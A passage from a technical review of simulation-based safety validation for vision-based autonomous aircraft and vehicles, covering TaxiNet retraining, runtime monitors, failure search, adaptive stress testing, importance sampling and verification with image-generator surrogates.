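| Specialised | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the generic images. After this retraining, TaxiNet performed consistently throughout the day and under every type of cloud, so the morning and shadow problems were gone. The crossing remained a problem for both the generic and the Halton networks.

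The specialised network rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. It did worse than the other two new networks on the rest of the runway, probably because the number of images was fixed, so every extra image of the crossing replaced one from elsewhere. The share of scenes from the stretch between 400 and 1,200 m, for example, fell from 40% to 10%.

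Chance may explain some of the small differences in the table. If each rate comes from about 4,000 runs, as the generic network's does, the random choice of test conditions could explain the difference between 82% and 83% or between 0.6% and 0.5%. It is unlikely to explain the difference between 83% and 86%, but random variation in training might, because there is only one network of each kind.

Fremont and colleagues also tried to improve the generic network without retraining it from scratch. They added 20% more images to its training set and continued training for 20 epochs, or complete passes through the set. They did this with three kinds of extra images.

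| Extra images | Met the requirement |
|---|---|
| Random scenes, as before (the baseline) | 85% |
| Scenes concentrated on failures by an automatic search | 82% |
| Scenes from the runway crossing only | 73% |

Adding images of the crossing, a known weak spot, made the network worse than the baseline and worse than before the extra training. The study doesn't explain why, but the network may have adapted to images with hidden markings at the expense of normal ones. The automatic search had identified the weak spots well. After about 1,200 runs, it placed 95% of its scenes between 1,200 and 1,600 m and 5% in the first 200 m, but its images helped less than the same number of random ones. A list of failures is therefore not always a good training set, and engineers have to test the retrained system over the whole ODD, not just in the conditions that used to fail.

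TaxiNet was a prototype, and Fremont and colleagues call a failure rate of 14% clearly too high for a safety-critical system. The retrained networks also had an advantage in the tests, because the researchers trained and tested them on X-Plane's images of the same runway. The rise from 55% to 86% shows that engineers can use simulation to find and repair faults that appear in that simulation. It is no evidence that the retrained network would read real images better or work on another runway.

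### Modelling the network's errors

Each tick of a simulated run records a true state and the network's error in that state. With enough of these pairs, engineers can fit a statistical model of the errors and use it instead of the camera and the network. This model takes very little computing time because it needs no images. Corso and colleagues used a simple random error model in this way to calculate which errors are dangerous. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) cites a more elaborate example by Asaadi and colleagues, who used a Gaussian process to estimate how uncertain a network's outputs are for a given input. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that gives each prediction a measure of its uncertainty.

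The model has to preserve the order of the errors. A simple one that does is

$$
e_{t+1} = \mu + a\,(e_t - \mu) + w_t
$$

Here $e_t$ is the error at tick $t$, $\mu$ is the average error, $a$ is the correlation between one error and the next, and $w_t$ is a new random contribution. Engineers can estimate these from traces, separately for different conditions. At ten images per second, if the correlation takes five seconds to fall to 37%, $a$ is 0.98. Pooling all the errors and ignoring their order would in effect set $a$ to zero and greatly underestimate how far the aircraft strays.

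Traces also cover some states much better than others. At ten images per second, 4,000 runs of 30 seconds yield 1.2 million pairs, but if the system usually works, most of those pairs come from near the centreline. The error model is therefore least reliable far from the centreline, where errors are most dangerous. Engineers can collect more data there by starting extra runs in that region. Error models can also form part of a mathematical proof of safety, but they must then meet stricter requirements.

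### Monitors trained on simulated failures

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system during operation and warns of trouble, so that a person or a simpler backup controller can take over. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors for learned components into three types and compares them on runway detection during landing. The first type checks whether the operating conditions are within the ODD, the second rejects inputs that differ from the training data, and the third looks for anomalies in the network's internal state or outputs.

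Engineers can train a monitor on traces to predict whether the vehicle is about to violate its specification, using the outcome of each run to label the moments that led to a failure. The checks above do not predict this directly. For example, a monitor of operating conditions would not have warned of TaxiNet's problem with shadows, because a clear afternoon lies within an ODD of daylight on a marked runway.

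Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, searched in advance for failures of a whole taxiing system, trained a classifier to recognise images that could lead to one, and designed a fallback controller to take over when the classifier gave a warning. A follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), compared this method with labelling images by the size of the network's error. Those labels were a poor guide to system failures, because some large errors did no harm and some small ones led to a failure. Disagreement between five separately trained versions of TaxiNet did not predict system failures accurately either.

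Sharifi and colleagues trained a monitor to forecast how far a taxiing aircraft would be from its limits of 5 m and 5 degrees over the next three seconds. They ran 1,996 scenarios in X-Plane with TinyTaxiNet, a small open-source network for the taxiing task. The monitor used the scenario parameters and nine seconds of history to predict a range of values, and engineers could make it more cautious by acting on the worse end of the range. The table gives the results of the best of four forecasting models. Precision is the share of warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted.

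| Limit | Setting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m from the centreline | Middle of the range | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| 5 m from the centreline | Most cautious | 92.4% | 100.0% |
| 5 degrees of heading error | Middle of the range | 80.4% | 61.8% |
| 5 degrees of heading error | Most cautious | 30.8% | 93.2% |

The distance results look better than they are. In many runs, TinyTaxiNet followed an imaginary line more than 5 m from the centreline. The monitor's input included the aircraft's true distance in the preceding seconds, and it takes little skill to forecast that an aircraft already beyond the limit will stay there. On a real aircraft, this distance would have to come from another accurate source, such as satellite navigation, and an aircraft that had one would have less need of a camera. Heading was a harder test, and more than two thirds of the heading warnings at the most cautious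 setting were false.

Cheng and colleagues' monitor for Apollo is a small neural network that uses Apollo's internal messages instead of ground truth. Its input covers the last five frames, about a quarter of a second, and each decision takes 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Cheng and colleagues used the simulator's data only to label the traces, counting a frame as unsafe if a collision followed within three seconds. They trained one version for vehicles cutting in on a highway and another for an intersection without protected turns, each on up to six hours of random simulated runs, and then tested both on new runs.

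At the main setting, which was meant to flag no more than 5% of safe frames, the monitor warned of all 25 collisions on the highway and 98 of the 99 at the intersection. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision on the highway and 2.8 seconds before it at the intersection. A traditional indicator, the time to collision, warned of all 99 collisions at the intersection, but its median warning came only 1.1 seconds before the collision.

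False alarms are the weak point. Apollo's messages arrive 20 times per second, so flagging 5% of safe frames produces an average of one false alarm per second. The table's last column follows from the precision Cheng and colleagues report for whole runs.

| Situation | Target for flagged safe frames | Collisions with a warning | Collision-free runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 5% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
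| Highway | 1% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Intersection | 5% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Intersection | 1% | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |

A car that braked at every warning would have braked needlessly in most of the safe runs at the 5% setting. The stricter setting nearly eliminates needless braking at the intersection but misses about a third of the collisions. On the highway, the median first warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision, so at least half of the first warnings came before the three-second period in which the labels count a frame as unsafe. Some of these may have been genuine early warnings and others false alarms that happened to precede a crash. Requiring three flagged frames in a row, which removes isolated false alarms, still caught all 25 highway collisions and 91 of the 99 at the intersection.

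A correct warning is only useful if the response to it prevents the failure. Engineers can check this well in simulation because they can run the same scenario with and without the monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, explains that this comparison shows which failures the monitor prevented and which interventions were unnecessary. It cites a taxiing monitor by Cofer and colleagues that prevented every runway departure in their experimental data. Cheng and colleagues measured only the warnings, so their study does not show how many of the collisions braking would have prevented.

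A monitor may not need thousands of runs. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes one that warns a pilot when the aircraft's predicted state resembles states from earlier unsafe flights. Each version needed only 50 unsafe flights, all simulated, and the tests covered 500 more. The system used no camera or neural estimator, and a monitor that has to handle varied images and traffic would probably need more flights.

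The choice of runs matters as well as their number. Cheng and colleagues spent another six hours simulating runs similar to those in which their monitor had made the largest errors, then retrained it. For comparison, they spent the same time on random runs and on a search for collisions. The table shows the share of unsafe frames that each version of the monitor recognised at the 5% setting.

| Additional runs | Highway | Intersection |
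|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Random | 42.6% | 69.5% |
| Search for collisions | 39.9% | 65.8% |
| Near the monitor's own errors | 56.4% | 75.0% |

On the highway, the extra random runs and the extra collisions made the monitor recognise fewer unsafe frames. Only the runs chosen for the monitor's errors helped in both situations.

Traces can also guide the search for new failures of the driving system itself. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) search simulated CARLA runs for near misses, in which a forecast of the car's possible next states suggests that it came close to failing. They then rerun those scenarios with small changes. This method exposed more than twice as many failures as a random approach.

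## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

Engineers want to know whether any scenario within the ODD makes the system violate its specification, and how probable such a violation is in service. Searching for such a scenario is called falsification, and a single failed run shows that one exists. Estimating the probability also requires knowing how often the conditions of each run occur. A search can find a failure that would happen once in a million years, and a system can pass thousands of runs despite a failure that a large fleet would encounter every month.

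### Search methods

Random sampling draws each run from the scenario distribution, as Fremont and colleagues did in their main TaxiNet campaign. It requires only that distribution, and all runs can go in parallel because none depends on another's result. But a failure that occurs in one of every 100,000 runs takes 100,000 runs on average to appear, or 35 days of simulated time at 30 seconds per run.

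Halton sampling needs only the parameter ranges and covers them more evenly than random sampling. TaxiNet failed on runs that started in a stretch of about 150 m around the runway crossing. Fifteen random starts along the 2,000 m runway have a 31% chance of missing this stretch. The first 15 values of a Halton sequence can lie 125 m apart, in which case at least one falls inside the stretch. The advantage shrinks as the number of parameters grows, because 15 runs leave most combinations of six parameters untested.

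Neither method uses the results of earlier runs. The next three do, and for this they need a robustness value or a similar score.

Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators because it uses the results so far to choose each run. After a few initial runs, it fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the robustness value of untested scenarios, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It then simulates the most promising scenario, adds the result to the data and refits the model. Suppose the model predicts a margin of 0.6 m for 10 a.m., with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and 0.9 m for 2 p.m., with a standard deviation of 0.6 m. Two standard deviations below the prediction, the margin is still 0.4 m at 10 a.m. but −0.3 m at 2 p.m., so the next run is set at 2 p.m. The method works best with few parameters and assumes that similar scenarios have similar robustness values.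 It can miss a sudden drop, such as the one at TaxiNet's runway crossing, that lies between two runs with safe margins.

The cross-entropy method adjusts a whole probability distribution instead of choosing one scenario at a time:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios, at first from the original distribution.
2. Simulate them and rank them by robustness value.
3. Keep the worst, for example the lowest 10%.
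4. Shift the distribution so that it produces more scenarios like these, and start again.

Fremont and colleagues used this method in the automatic search that homed in on TaxiNet's runway crossing. The method needs batches large enough for the worst scenarios to show a real pattern, and a type of distribution that can describe the failures. A single bell curve over the time of day, for example, cannot cover failures at dawn and in the afternoon without also covering noon.

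Evolutionary search treats a set of scenarios as a population. The version in *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) begins with scenarios spread over the parameter ranges. It selects parents, favouring those closest to failure, and combines their parameters to produce children. If one parent has a car at 50 km/h and a pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead, and the other has a car at 30 km/h and a pedestrian 10 m ahead, a child could take 50 km/h from the first and 10 m from the second. Random mutations then slightly change some of the values. The program simulates the children and keeps the most critical scenarios for the next generation. Evolutionary search can handle mixed parameters, such as speeds and numbers of lanes, but it typically needs hundreds of runs, and the population may converge on one failure.

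Crowding affects other guided searches too. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) notes that falsification tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe one. A long list of failures may therefore contain few distinct ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of scenarios in which only four were distinct, while 48 others differed from them only in objects irrelevant to the vehicle's driving policy.

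### Searching with two simulators

Simulators with realistic physics and sensors are slow, so engineers may want to search for failures in a faster simulator and confirm them in a realistic one. Sorokin and colleagues included this scheme as a baseline, and it did badly. Their fast simulators used simplified vehicle motion and gave the driving software the true positions of obstacles. They ran 1.8 to 4 times faster than the realistic ones, CARLA and BeamNG, but scenarios that failed in the realistic simulators often passed in the fast ones. The scheme missed those failures because it reran only the scenarios that failed in the fast simulator.

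SimFusion instead trains a classifier to predict whether both simulators would give the same verdict on a new scenario. The training data came from 592 scenarios run in both simulators. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini, a compact driving system, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner. During the evolutionary search, SimFusion uses the simulator that needs less computation if the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, and the more computationally demanding one otherwise.

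The table shows the average number of failures per search, counting only those confirmed in the compute-intensive simulator. All methods had the same time to search, not counting the final confirmation.

| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Costly simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, Autoware Mini | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Cut-in, Autoware Mini | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Lane change in traffic, FrenetiX | 6 | 16 | 44 |

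Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the more computationally demanding simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. Sorokin and colleagues credit the learned predictions, but a control experiment suggests that most of the gain came from simply mixing the two simulators. When they chose the simulator at random for each scenario, SimFusion's advantage over this random choice was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX.

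The low-fidelity simulator also missed failures. When the researchers repeated a sample of its passing cases in the high-fidelity simulator, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the FrenetiX scenario. The problem could be worse for a camera-based system, because a low-fidelity simulator that supplies true positions never runs the neural estimator and so cannot reveal failures that begin with a misread image.

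### Adaptive stress testing

The searches described so far choose a scenario before the run begins. Adaptive stress testing also chooses a disturbance, such as image noise or a gust of wind, at every step of the run. It looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method's best-known application, in which Lee and colleagues looked for the most likely flight paths that end in a mid-air collision even with a prototype collision avoidance system in use.

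The method turns the search into a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, give this reward for a disturbance $a$ in state $s$:

$$
R(s,a) =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if the system has failed}\\
\log p(a) & \text{if the run continues}\\
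-\alpha - \beta\,\mathrm{Dist}(s) & \text{if the run ends without a failure}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $p(a)$ is the likelihood of the disturbance and $\mathrm{Dist}(s)$ measures how far the system is from failing. The penalties $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are very large, so the program first learns to cause a failure. After that, it can gain reward only by using more likely disturbances. The likelihood of a sequence of independent disturbances is the product of their individual likelihoods, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum of rewards.

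Julian and colleagues tested a small neural network in X-Plane on nearly the same taxiing task as Katz and colleagues, using one image per second. They first ran 400 ordinary simulations, 100 for each of four cloud conditions, with random starting positions up to 5 m from the centreline and headings up to 20 degrees off its direction. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was 0.29 m from the centreline on average and never more than 1.015 m away. Its heading error was below 2 degrees in every run.

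They then used the search to disturb the images. Searching over new values for all 128 pixels at every step would have been too large a problem, so they used Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks. For each image, Marabou computed the pixel changes, each no larger than a limit $\delta$, that would shift the network's output the most in a given direction. The search then selected only $\delta$ and the direction. A run counted as a failure if the aircraft was more than 10 m from the centreline before it had travelled 200 m along the runway.

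One of the two optimisers was Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree whose branches are sequences of disturbances, and repeats three steps:

1. It follows the branches that have earned the most reward so far, while also giving rarely tried ones a chance.
2. It adds a new disturbance at the end of a branch and simulates the next step.
3. It estimates how the rest of the run would go and updates the value of every branch on the way.

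The search has to return the simulator to an earlier state to explore different branches from it. Julian and colleagues also assumed that the same disturbance always has the same effect, so getting different results from repeated runs with identical inputs would make their search unreliable.

The table gives results for a search that could only push the output as far as possible to one side or the other. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

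| Largest change per pixel | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.020 | No failure; aircraft stayed within 5 m |
| 0.027 | No failure |
| 0.028 | Failure after 26 steps |
| 0.035 | Failure after 21 steps |
| 0.040 | Failure after 11 steps |

A change of 0.028 is about 7 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary greyscale image. At 0.040, disturbances that constantly pushed the aircraft to one side were enough to take it off the taxiway. At 0.035 this no longer worked, and the search found a less obvious sequence that first turned the aircraft right, then sharply left and off the taxiway.

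The other optimiser was a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to estimate the future reward of each disturbance in each state. It took 24 to 36 hours, compared with one to six for the tree search, but the result worked from any starting state instead of just one. With six disturbance levels, it also found a more likely failure than the tree search did.

The researchers traced the failures to the gaps between the centreline's painted dashes. When the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap, the same limit on pixel changes allowed much larger changes in the network's output. To check this, they repeated the attack from different starting points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway otherwise.

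This is useful for redesigning the network, but it doesn't show how often the aircraft would leave a real taxiway. The likelihood $p(a)$ depends only on the size of the disturbance, so the most harmful pattern Marabou can compute is assigned the same likelihood as random noise of the same size. When Julian and colleagues replaced Marabou with the worst of 5,000 random patterns at each step, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m at a limit of 0.035. They left more realistic disturbances, such as skid marks and puddles, for future work.

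### A commercial truck planner

Most early studies of adaptive stress testing used simple research systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a commercial planner for automated trucks. The simulator models another vehicle cutting in ahead of the truck, without generating camera images. To represent perception errors, the search adds errors to the other vehicle's position at every step.

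The researchers compared adaptive stress testing with random sampling and with diffusion-based failure sampling. This last method resembles the cross-entropy method, but it generates whole sequences of errors with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. After each round, it retrains the model on the 30% of sequences that brought the vehicles closest together.

| Method | Runs in the final test | Runs with a collision |
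|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |

All three rows describe the same planner in the same scenario, so none of the percentages can be read directly as the truck's collision risk. The rates for the two guided methods mainly measure how well each search had learned to cause collisions. Adaptive stress testing found more collisions than the other guided method, but they required errors that were much less likely, and nearly all followed a similar pattern. The other method's collisions involved errors about as likely as those in random runs. Warner and colleagues attribute five of its nine collisions to the planner and judge the other four physically unavoidable.

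The likelihoods depend on assumed sensor errors rather than measurements from a real sensor. The researchers assumed errors as large as a safety requirement might allow, with a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance along the road, or 2 m at a distance of 50 m. If real errors are smaller, the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation. The study does not estimate the probability of a collision.

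### What a run of successes proves

Random sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs, and this result does say something about probability. Suppose each run fails with an unknown probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ runs pass is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0
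$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$
p \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

If the true probability of failure were higher than $3/n$, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs, so engineers can state with 95% confidence that it is at most $3/n$. For Warner and colleagues' 2,000 runs, the bound is 0.15%, or one collision in about 670 cut-ins with the assumed errors. For Julian and colleagues' 400 ordinary taxi runs, it is 0.75%.

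Safety targets in aviation are far lower. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, reproduce a standard scale on which a catastrophic failure may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. The same formula with hours in place of runs gives

$$
n \approx \frac{3}{10^{-9}} = 3 \text{ billion hours}
$$

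This is about 342,000 years of flight without a failure. A thousand simulators, each running ten times faster than real time, would take 34 years to complete it. If one failure occurred during that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

Component targets can be easier to meet. In an example from Durand and colleagues, a neural network finds the runway during landing, and other navigation sources and monitors check its output. The network's target is one failure in 10,000 approaches. Supporting that target would take 30,000 approaches without a failure.

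The bound holds only if the runs are independent and come from the distribution of conditions in service. It does not apply to 2,000 runs from a guided search, because each run depends on earlier ones.

### Importance sampling

To estimate a rare probability instead of just bounding it takes even more random runs. If engineers want the typical error of the estimate to be a fraction $\epsilon$ of the probability itself, they need about

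$$
N \approx \frac{1}{p\,\epsilon^2}
$$

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million runs with plain random sampling. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that even millions of software-in-the-loop runs take a long time on a computing cluster, so it calls for more sophisticated methods such as importance sampling.

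In importance sampling, engineers deliberately simulate dangerous conditions too often and then correct for it. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in service and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. Each failed run counts with the weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$
\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]
$$

The last factor is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Suppose a landing system fails in 2% of landings in fog and never in clear weather, and that 0.1% of landings are in fog. The true failure probability is 0.001 × 0.02, or 20 in a million. In 10,000 random runs, only about ten would be in fog, and there would be an 82% chance of seeing no failures.

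If engineers instead put fog in half of the runs, they get about 5,000 foggy runs and 100 failures. The weight of a foggy run is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

$$
\hat{\mu} = \frac{100 \times 0.002}{10{,}000} = 0.00002
$$

This is the correct value, with a typical error of 10%. Random sampling would need five million runs to match that accuracy. Without the weights, the 100 failures would give an estimated failure probability of 1%, which is 500 times too high.

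The estimate is correct on average only if the test includes every condition that can cause a failure. Delecki and colleagues express this as a requirement that $q(x)$ be greater than zero wherever a failure has a non-zero probability in service. But a small $q(x)$ can be almost as bad as zero. Suppose the landing system also fails in one in 100,000 clear landings, for a reason nobody suspects. The true probability is now 30 in a million. There is a 95% chance that the 5,000 clear runs contain no failure, and the estimate then stays at about 20 in a million. If they do contain one, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 220 in a million. Any single campaign is therefore likely to give a wrong estimate, even though the estimate is right on average. Before trusting an estimate, engineers should check whether a few runs with large weights dominate it.

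The problem grows when the test changes conditions at every step, because the run's weight is then the product of its steps' weights. A 30-second run with ten images per second has 300 steps. Its weight is about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ if each step has a weight of 0.9, and more than two trillion if each step has a weight of 1.1. According to Delecki and colleagues, the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of quantities the test varies, unless engineers choose $q$ well.

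Their own method learns a $q$ that depends on the vehicle's current state. On a simulated pendulum, it learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning, so it found failures on both sides. On four test problems, it gave more accurate estimates than random sampling and other versions of importance sampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses the remaining uncertainty with an estimator whose error bound holds at a stated confidence after a finite number of runs.

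### Estimating rare events in driving and landing

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) was an early application of rare-event simulation to a complete driving system. The researchers simulated about 2 km of the I-80 highway in California with five other vehicles, whose behaviour was learned from recordings of real traffic. The scenario parameters included the vehicles' starting positions and speeds and 404 numbers that controlled how the other drivers behaved. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The researchers used the cross-entropy method to learn a sampling distribution that produced dangerous runs more often, and importance sampling to correct the estimated probability of a dangerous run for this oversampling.

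The table shows their results at the strictest threshold for a driving system that mainly used lidar. The numbers after the ± signs are standard errors.

| Method | Runs used for the estimate | Dangerous runs per million |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 |
| Random sampling | 100,000 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy method and importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |

With the same number of runs, the standard error fell by more than a third. For a second system, which used a neural network to drive from camera images, the learned distribution produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as random sampling. O'Kelly and colleagues summarise the gain as 2 to 20 times. However, the comparison in the table leaves out the runs used to learn the distribution, which for the lidar system totalled 500,000 (100 rounds of 5,000). These extra runs are worthwhile if engineers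 can reuse what they learn. Here, the settings that worked for the lidar system also worked for the camera system, which needed only 20,000 learning runs.

In the learned distribution, the other vehicles boxed in the car under test, and those behind it were 20% faster.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) combines Bayesian optimisation with importance sampling. It uses a statistical model that takes little compute to guide the search, and weights the results by how likely the conditions are in operation. Durand and colleagues applied the method to their runway detector, varying only the distance to the runway and the angle of approach. They deliberately stopped it after 33 iterations, when it estimated a failure probability of 0.58%, or 58 times the target. The results also showed where the failures were, and the researchers suggest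 that a developer could switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the target. The test was open-loop, running the detector on single images, so it does not show how often a missed runway would lead to an unsafe landing.

Subset simulation splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For a collision with a probability of one in a million, engineers could first estimate how often two vehicles come within 20 m of each other, then how often those cases get within 10 m, and so on down to a collision. If each of six stages has a probability of 10%, the product is one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, the estimate takes 6,000 runs, whereas 6,000 random runs would have only a 0.6% chance of containing a collision. To get enough runs at each stage, the method makes small random changes to the most dangerous runs from the previous stage.

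*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that also collected practitioners' views, recommends subset simulation for estimating failure probabilities in rare but realistic traffic. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but considered large numbers of scenario parameters a key limitation.

### The assumed distribution

Every estimate in these studies holds only for the assumed distribution of scenarios. In the landing example, if fog occurred in 1% of landings instead of 0.1%, the failure probability would be 200 in a million instead of 20. Engineers could correct the estimate without new simulations by recalculating the weights.

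In traffic, the behaviour of other drivers has a similar effect. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares a Gaussian and a shifted power-law model of how vehicles accelerate and brake. Extreme actions are far rarer under the Gaussian model. In large simulations, its crash rate was significantly lower than the real-world baseline, while the power-law model's rate did not differ significantly from the baseline. Two models can therefore behave similarly in everyday traffic but give very different crash rates, because crashes depend on rare, extreme actions.

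In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose independent safety tests that address this problem. They start with a model of normal traffic based on recorded driving, make dangerous events more frequent, and use importance sampling to recover the crash rate in normal traffic. They also include a set of predefined scenarios, similar to a driving test, partly because failures also happen in ordinary conditions. In one study they cite, more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Their tests evaluate decisions in traffic and assume that the system's functions work properly. To estimate the effect of perception errors, engineers would also need realistic distributions of light, weather and everything else that changes the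 image.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that some studies give failure rates without statistical evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes.

### When a search finds nothing

A guided search may find no failures because the search is poor. Julian and colleagues kept the network and the pixel limit the same while changing the search. Random patterns produced no failure, and the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centreline, but Marabou's patterns made it leave the taxiway. The search's settings also matter. When Warner and colleagues tuned their stress test, changing the learning rate alone lowered the share of runs with a collision from 96% to 3%.

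To draw a conclusion from a search that finds no failures, engineers need a coverage argument, which explains why the search would have found a failure if one existed. For random sampling, the bound of $3/n$ serves this purpose. For a grid, engineers can use a limit on how quickly the robustness value changes. Suppose they can show that it changes by at most 0.5 m for every 100 m the starting point moves. If they test every 100 m and every run passes with a margin of at least 0.3 m, no start in between can fail, because it is at most 50 m from a tested one and its margin is at most 0.25 m smaller.

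The limit is hard to justify. For TaxiNet, a limit estimated from the rest of the runway would have been far too low for the sudden drop at the crossing. For guided searches, engineers can plant known faults in the system and count how many the search finds. If it misses three out of ten, its failure to find real faults is weak evidence that there are none. Even if it finds all ten, this is evidence only about faults that resemble the planted ones.

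## Replacing the simulated camera with a model that can be verified

Each simulated run tests one starting state and one sequence of images, so simulation cannot cover the infinitely many states between those tested. Formal verification covers them by calculating with whole sets of states. For example, a verification program can take every starting position between 2.0 and 2.2 m from the centreline and compute, at each time step, a region that must contain every state the aircraft could reach. If these regions never touch the edge of the runway, the aircraft cannot leave the runway from any of those starting positions.

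This calculation needs a formula for every part of the loop. The controller and the dynamics have simple formulas, and a neural network is a long formula made of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions. Only the camera lacks a usable formula. A photorealistic simulator draws one image for one exact state with a rendering program far too complicated for verification tools, and nobody knows an equation for a real camera's view. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) gives this as one reason direct formal verification is impractical. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), Cai, Fan and Bak point out that even the requirement is hard to state. "All images with a car 5 metres ahead" has no precise mathematical meaning, because the car's appearance, the weather and the other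 objects on the road can all vary.

Researchers therefore replace the camera with a perception surrogate, a compact model that verification tools can process. It can take two forms. An image generator $g$ replaces only the camera and produces an image from the state $s_t$ and a few extra numbers $z_t$, called latents, which stand for everything else that affects the picture. An error model $M$ replaces the camera and the network together and gives the estimates that are possible, or their probabilities, in each state:

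$$
\hat{s}_t = n\big(g(s_t, z_t)\big) \quad\text{(image generator)} \qquad\qquad \hat{s}_t \in M(s_t) \quad\text{(error model)}
$$

### A generated camera for the taxiing aircraft

Katz and colleagues built their image generator by training a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 X-Plane images. A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from the training images. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's position, its heading and two latent variables, which were meant to capture differences such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

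Verification tools could not handle the usual GAN architecture, so the researchers trained a simpler network with four hidden layers to imitate the finished generator. When they trained a network this simple directly as a GAN, it appeared to produce only views of the gaps between the dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out much of what the camera captures.

They then connected the generator's output to the taxiing network's input. The combined network turns four numbers, two for the state and two latents, into a steering angle. The proof works as follows:

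1. Divide all positions up to 11 m from the centreline and all headings up to 30 degrees into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by 0.47 degrees.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle over all its states and all latents.
3. Use the dynamics to compute a rectangle that contains every possible next state.
4. Record every cell that this rectangle touches as a possible successor.

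Suppose a cell covers positions from 2.0 to 2.2 m and headings from 0 to 0.5 degrees, and the steering angle lies between −2.5 and −1.0 degrees. After a one-second step, the position is between 2.0 and 2.24 m and the heading is between −2.5 and −0.5 degrees. The program records all the cells in this range, although the aircraft may not be able to reach some of them.

To check that the aircraft stays on the runway, the program marks the cells beyond the edge as unsafe. It then marks every cell from which the aircraft might move to a marked cell in one step, and repeats this until nothing changes. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can't leave the runway. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The marked cells on the runway were near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. An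 aircraft that starts in one of these cells might still stay on the runway, because the rectangles may include states that never occur.

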